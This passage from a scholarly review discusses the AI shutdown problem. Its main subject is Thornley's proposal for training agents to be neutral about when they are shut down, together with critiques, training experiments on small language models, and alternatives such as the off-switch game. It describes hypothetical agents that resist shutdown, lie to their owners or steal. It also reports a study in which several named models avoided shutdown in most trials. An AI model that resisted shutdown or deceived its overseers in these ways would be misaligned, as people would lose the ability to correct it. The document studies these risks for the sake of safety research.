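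Any solution has to break at least one of the theorems' conditions. One option is to train the agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident that the dislike was strong and general enough. Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correction to the agent's utility that changes with the situation, so that the agent is always indifferent to the button. Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents still fail to be safe to shut down. Thornley would instead drop the condition that the agent's preferences are complete.

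### Preferences only between runs of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions up to shutdown. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, an agent that makes paperclips prefers five to four if shutdown comes at the same time in both cases. It has no preference between five paperclips with early shutdown and four, or four thousand, with late shutdown.

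The theory defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. The theory therefore doesn't require the agent to have desires in any richer sense.

Such gaps expose the agent to the money pumps for incomplete preferences, which it can escape through resolute choice. Thornley holds that for his purposes resolute choice need only be possible, not rational. Someone who defends incomplete preferences as rational must explain why it is rational to act on them in a way that avoids the loss, but a designer only needs a machine that avoids it. Training can penalise a machine for wasting its user's money by trading in circles, whatever philosophers conclude about sunk costs. However, training might teach the machine to fill the gaps in its preferences instead of keeping to its plans, which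 would not serve the designer's purpose.

### The steps to neutrality

One objection is that an agent that chooses at random between different lengths of time before shutdown would resist shutdown half the time. Thornley answers that a capable agent in the real world always chooses between lotteries over shutdown times rather than between certain ones, and that every shutdown time possible under one option is possible under the others. Resisting shutdown might give a 1% chance of early shutdown and a 99% chance of late shutdown, while allowing it might reverse these chances. A capable agent would not give any shutdown time a probability of exactly zero, because no evidence could then convince it that shutdown would come then, and it would accept ruinous bets against shutdown at that time.

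He calls two lotteries same-length if they give some probability to exactly the same shutdown times. The argument then has three steps.

First, given three further conditions, POST extends from trajectories to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. One of these conditions is Negative Dominance, the principle that Lederman studied. If two lotteries have no shutdown time in common, then by POST the agent has no preference between any outcome of one and any outcome of the other. By Negative Dominance, it therefore has no preference between the lotteries.

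The next step is the principle that an agent with no preference between some lotteries will not pay to shift probability between them. For example, an ice-cream shop is giving away an ice cream and spins a wheel to choose the flavour. A customer has no preference between the flavours. For a dollar, the person at the counter will tilt the wheel towards a flavour of the customer's choice, though every flavour will remain possible. Thornley thinks the customer will keep her dollar, whether she finds the flavours equally good or cannot rank them.

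Any lottery over shutdown times is a mixture of what the agent would get if shut down early, what it would get if shut down late, and so on. The agent has no preference between these parts, so it is neutral, meaning that it never gives up anything to make one shutdown time more likely than another.

A paperclip-making agent shows the result. Its owners want to switch it off, and resisting them costs it one paperclip at the start.

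| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected number of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting, whether shutdown comes early or late, so the neutral agent always allows it.

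Thornley thinks most real cases have this form, because resistance takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goals. In these cases, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good as resisting at every shutdown time and better at one. An agent that follows maximality therefore won't resist, however many other options it has.

### The tax-dodger and the windscreen

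*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) compares the neutral agent to a tax-dodger, who reasons that he will either go to jail or not, and that in both cases he will be richer if he hasn't paid his taxes. But paying makes jail less likely, which is an excellent reason to pay.

Thornley considers a similar case from the philosopher James Joyce. A shady character asks a driver for $10 to protect her car. Whether she returns to a smashed windscreen or an intact one, she will wish she had kept the $10, but she should pay because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley replies that this argument depends on her preferring to pay and have an intact windscreen over keeping the money and having a smashed one. The agent has no corresponding preference for two paperclips with late shutdown over one with early shutdown, because those trajectories have different lengths.

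The reply answers the charge that the agent acts against its own preferences. Dominance reasoning misled the smoker because it compared outcomes one state at a time, and so ignored her preference for a long life as a non-smoker over a short one as a smoker. The neutral agent has no similar preference. It does not prefer any possible outcome of resisting shutdown to any possible outcome of allowing it, so by Negative Dominance it must not prefer resisting.

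But an agent that does not prefer to resist shutdown might not prefer to allow it either, and so might resist half the time. Only the ice-cream principle ensures that it always allows shutdown, and someone who accepts Hare's prospectism can reject that principle. Suppose a set of utility functions represents the customer's preferences, and on one of them chocolate is worth $100 more than the other flavours. On that function, a much better chance of chocolate is worth paying a dollar for, so prospectism permits the bribe. Likewise, if one of the agent's utility functions ranks every long run far above every short one, prospectism permits resisting shutdown. A preferential gap about shutdown times is therefore not enough to make an agent neutral.

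To defend the principle, Thornley supposes that the shop lets customers choose a flavour or spin the wheel on Mondays, but that on Tuesdays they can only spin. It would be strange for a customer who is content to spin on Monday to pay to tilt the wheel on Tuesday, even though each choice may be defensible on its own, like refusing one of Elga's bets.

He also expects ordinary training to teach the principle. Suppose a robot fetches coffee for a user who does not mind which of two identical cups it brings. Bribing the barista to hand over the right-hand cup more often would waste the user's money, so training would discourage it. For a designer, this argument is better than the one about Mondays because it holds whether or not the bribe is irrational. However, it requires the robot to apply what it learned about coffee cups to its own shutdown.

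### When resistance is free or pays for itself

A neutral agent may still resist shutdown if doing so requires no sacrifice. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. Building the factory elsewhere would mean fewer paperclips, whatever the shutdown time, so the agent has no better option. Thornley suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

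A comment on *The shutdown problem*, an Alignment Forum post about incomplete preferences, describes a more worrying case. Tricking people or hiding things from them may often help the agent no matter when it is shut down, and can also prevent shutdown as a side effect. For example, a lie that wins the agent a bigger factory might also keep its owners from seeing any reason to switch it off. More buttons would not help, because the people who could press them would see no reason to.

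The agent might also treat successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose it would conclude, after resisting and avoiding early shutdown, that it could make ten paperclips later. Allowing shutdown still yields more paperclips if shutdown comes early (one rather than none), but resisting now yields more if it comes late (ten rather than three). Neutrality then permits either choice. Thornley replies that success after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer an attempt so feeble that it raises the chance of late shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001. This is reassuring if the agent judges its own power as he expects, but the numbers are stipulated, and another agent might learn more from a serious attempt.

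Another problem is called managing the news. Suppose an agent has already earned $2 and is about to receive news about what it can still earn. If the news is bad, it will earn nothing more and be shut down late. If the news is good, it will probably be shut down early, but it will earn another $3 if it is shut down late. Before the news arrives, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the news is good.

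| Option | Chance of early shutdown with $2 | Chance of late shutdown with $2 | Chance of late shutdown with $5 | Average if early | Average if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not interfere | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $2 | $2.50 |
| Build the robot | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $2 | $3.33 |

The robot makes late shutdown look more profitable, because more of the agent's late shutdowns now follow good news. If building the robot is free, a neutral agent builds it. If building it costs $1, the averages fall to $1 and $2.33, and the agent does not build it. Once good news has arrived, the agent would not itself pay to resist shutdown, because paying would only leave it with less money at each shutdown time.

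The agent thus wants in advance to do something it will later refuse to do, and Thornley shows that this violates independence. It is like the agent that paid $1 to have a lottery ticket removed. If it could have resisted shutdown itself just as effectively for less than the robot cost, building the robot is a dominated plan. Such losses could also give it a reason to change its own preferences. Thornley expects both commitments and self-modification to be costly, and thinks people can make them more so. He adds that a neutral agent will not pay to hide its actions, because hiding them would only change when it is shut down. It will build the robot openly if that is slightly cheaper, even if its owners will then almost certainly switch it off.

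The same point applies if the agent creates other agents to help it. An exact copy would be neutral too, and copying is easy. To build a helper that resists shutdown, the agent would have to train one, and it would not spend resources to keep that training secret. But POST itself does not rule out such a helper if building it looks worthwhile at every possible shutdown time.

### Getting useful work out of it

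The comment on *The shutdown problem* also says that agents of this kind are crippled because they do not invest. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn nothing now but $3 later, with a 1% chance that shutdown comes before the $3 arrives. Taking the dollar is better if shutdown comes early and investing is better if it comes late, so neutrality does not determine which the agent chooses.

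The July 2026 version of Thornley's paper uses a stronger condition, Neutrality+, which he derives from POST and further assumptions. For each possible shutdown time, the agent calculates the expected utility an option would have if shutdown came then. It then adds these figures without weighting them by how likely the option makes each shutdown time, and chooses the option with the highest total. If a dollar counts equally at both times, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

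The designer sets how much a dollar counts at each time by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable gambles. If early shutdown is unlikely, for example, she can make early dollars count for less. The agent then behaves like a maximiser that is certain it cannot affect when it will shut down, although the agent's own beliefs about this can be accurate.

In deployment, such an agent has complete preferences between the options it faces, because they are all same-length lotteries. The gaps in its preferences matter during training, when it chooses between definite shutdown times and learns to ignore the differences between them.

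A neutral agent still has reason to avoid some kinds of damage. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a car accident does not count. A litter-collecting robot that expects the signal at the same time whatever it does will wait for a gap in the traffic, because an accident would reduce the work it could do before the signal.

A neutral agent can, however, be reckless about behaviour that leads its owners to switch it off. In Thornley's example, an agent can work honestly for $1 or steal $2, and it earns another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. For any given shutdown time, stealing yields $1 more, so the neutral agent steals. The user's expected balance is then $3, compared with $100 if the agent had worked.

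He replies that other imperfectly aligned agents will also do things people dislike, and that this one at least lets people shut it down and retrain it. After a theft, its designers could teach it to value avoiding crime, so that stealing became the worse option at each shutdown time. They would then need to get only the neutrality right on the first attempt and could improve the agent's other preferences later. The reply is strong if the early mistakes are small, but shutting the agent down does not undo great harm it has already caused.

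Another invented example shows that the user can end up with a dominated option.

| Plan | Early shutdown | Middle shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 (probability 0.90) | $5 (probability 0.05) | $10 (probability 0.05) |
| B | $0 (probability 0.05) | $4 (probability 0.05) | $10 (probability 0.90) |

The neutral agent chooses plan A, because it is $1 better in the middle case and equal in the others. But plan B gives the user a higher chance of reaching every amount of money up to $10, so B stochastically dominates A if the user cares only about money. B does not dominate A by the agent's own preferences, because the agent does not regard $10 with late shutdown as better than $0 with early shutdown.

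### Training agents to be neutral

Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, reported in 2026 on whether training can produce such agents. Some of their agents moved around small grids collecting coins of different values. Each grid had a default shutdown time and a button that delayed shutdown. In one grid, the most an agent could collect was a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run.

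An ordinary reward for coins would teach the agent to press the delay button every time. The researchers used a reward called DReST instead. The agent plays a series of 32 games in grids that look the same to it, and in game i a coin of value c earns

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it has chosen, so the best short run and the best long run have the same basic reward. The number of available lengths is k, n is the number of earlier games in which the agent chose the present length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose long runs in its first four games, then a fifth long run earns 0.9² = 0.81 times the basic reward, while a short run earns 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 times. The agent therefore does best to vary the length and to collect as much as it can at each length.

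The researchers measured neutrality by how evenly the agent spread its choices over the run lengths, from 0 if it always chose the same one to 1 if it chose each of two equally often. They measured usefulness as the average fraction it collected of the coins available in a run of the length it chose. On new grids, agents trained with two standard methods scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. Their usefulness was 11% and 18% higher than that of agents trained on the ordinary reward, although those agents had done better on the training grids.

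Cullen and colleagues also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offered four options: a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. On new tasks, Qwen's probability of choosing a long run fell from 0.995 before training to 0.487 after, and Llama's fell from 0.789 to 0.502. After training, both models almost always avoided the bad runs.

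The harder test used lotteries, which the models had not seen in this training. In each of 500 prompts, a model could make late shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at each shutdown time. As in the paperclip example, doing so raised its expected score.

| Model | Average probability of paying, before | After | Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
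| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

These results are encouraging because the models had trained only on choices that involved no chance. But neutrality requires the probability of paying to be zero. A model that always gave its most likely answer would almost never pay, while one that sampled its answers from these probabilities would pay in about a quarter of cases.

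Control tests also suggest that the two models learned different things. In one test, influencing shutdown raised both the expected score and the score at each shutdown time, so a neutral agent should influence it. Qwen favoured doing so, but Llama became reluctant. Llama may have learned something closer to a general aversion to influencing shutdown than to neutrality. That aversion would make Llama easier to switch off in these tests, but the theory of neutrality could not be used to predict when it would hold. Neither model was capable enough for its resistance to be dangerous, so the experiments do not show whether the training would work on a model that was.

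### The cost in performance

The usefulness score doesn't count what an agent loses by sometimes choosing the shorter run. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent scores perfectly if it chooses each length half the time and collects the best coin available at that length. It averages 3, although it could have had 4 every time by always choosing the longer run. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit. If the coin in the longer run were worth 4,000, a perfectly neutral agent would average 2,001 and lose an average of 1,999.

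The agent in this example never loses more than half of the total, because it still takes the long run half the time. With ten possible lengths, the loss could approach nine tenths. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would better match the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They chose their measure because an agent would have to prefer longer runs to do well on expected coins, and such preferences might lead it to resist shutdown.

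The grid also overstates one part of the loss. A real-world agent would choose between lotteries, so it would not have to toss a coin over how long to run. It would ignore its effect on the shutdown time, which does no harm when its owners set that time sensibly on their own. The loss remains when the agent's conduct affects that time, as in the theft example, and it has no limit there as well. If the later earnings were $100,000 instead of $100, stealing would cost the user about $98,000 on average.

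Whether this drawback is worth accepting depends partly on how likely capable agents are to resist shutdown. Thorstad thinks existing arguments have not shown that it would be hard to switch off an agent that was about to cause a catastrophe. He discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply.

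Thorstad is right that a model's continuing to work on its maths problems is weak evidence about catastrophes. But if clear instructions keep models from resisting, the designer must still rely on models to obey instructions when they have a strong reason not to, and POST is meant for agents whose obedience nobody can guarantee.

### Routes that keep maximisation

Thorstad also thinks the first theorem ignores what happens when a person asks an agent to stop. His dog prefers to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when someone asks, because it cares about people's wishes or because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful.

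Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this idea in 2017 as the off-switch game. Suppose a robot assigns a 60% probability to its plan being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% probability to its being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets an owner who knows the plan's value decide, she will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A robot that maximises expected utility will therefore leave the switch to her. Good's theorem uses the same reasoning, since the owner's decision gives the robot free information. Benavoli and colleagues treat their lexical shutdown rule as a special case of a game like this, in which the owner's message includes the instruction to shut down.

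Sven Neth, in *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025), gives two reasons why the robot might not defer. It might not value learning, just as agents that follow the worst-case rule sometimes do not. Even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what its owner prefers. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is then worth 9 − 2 = 7. Deferring to an owner who judges perfectly is worth 9, but if she stops every bad plan and also a quarter of the good ones, deferring is worth only 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 = 6.75, so the robot goes ahead without her.

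Deference also requires the robot to aim at what its owner wants. A robot that cares only about paperclips may be very unsure what she wants and still have no reason to let her decide. A neutral agent would let her switch it off even if it cared only about paperclips, as long as resisting had some downside for it. This is the main advantage of POST over deference. Deference has the advantage of giving the robot a reason to avoid crimes that would get it switched off, if it knows that its owner would object to them.

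Rubi Hudson proposes changing the agent's goal so that it loses no reward by being shut down or retrained. At each step, the agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent the change without giving up any reward. If it accepts the change, it receives a reward based on that prediction. For example, if it expects 10 from continuing undisturbed, accepting shutdown also brings it 10, so it has no reason to give up any reward to resist. The agent can keep complete preferences and maximise its reward.

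This avoids the knife edge in the second theorem, because the compensation changes with the agent's prospects. If an extra discovery raises the value of continuing from 10 to 11, the reward for accepting shutdown also rises to 11. The method therefore depends on the agent's prediction of the value of continuing. An agent that could raise its reward by exaggerating would have a reason to do so, so Hudson has the agent make each prediction without regard to its later rewards. It is also hard to check a prediction of what would have happened without the shutdown after the agent has been shut down, so training would need some cases in which the agent continues.
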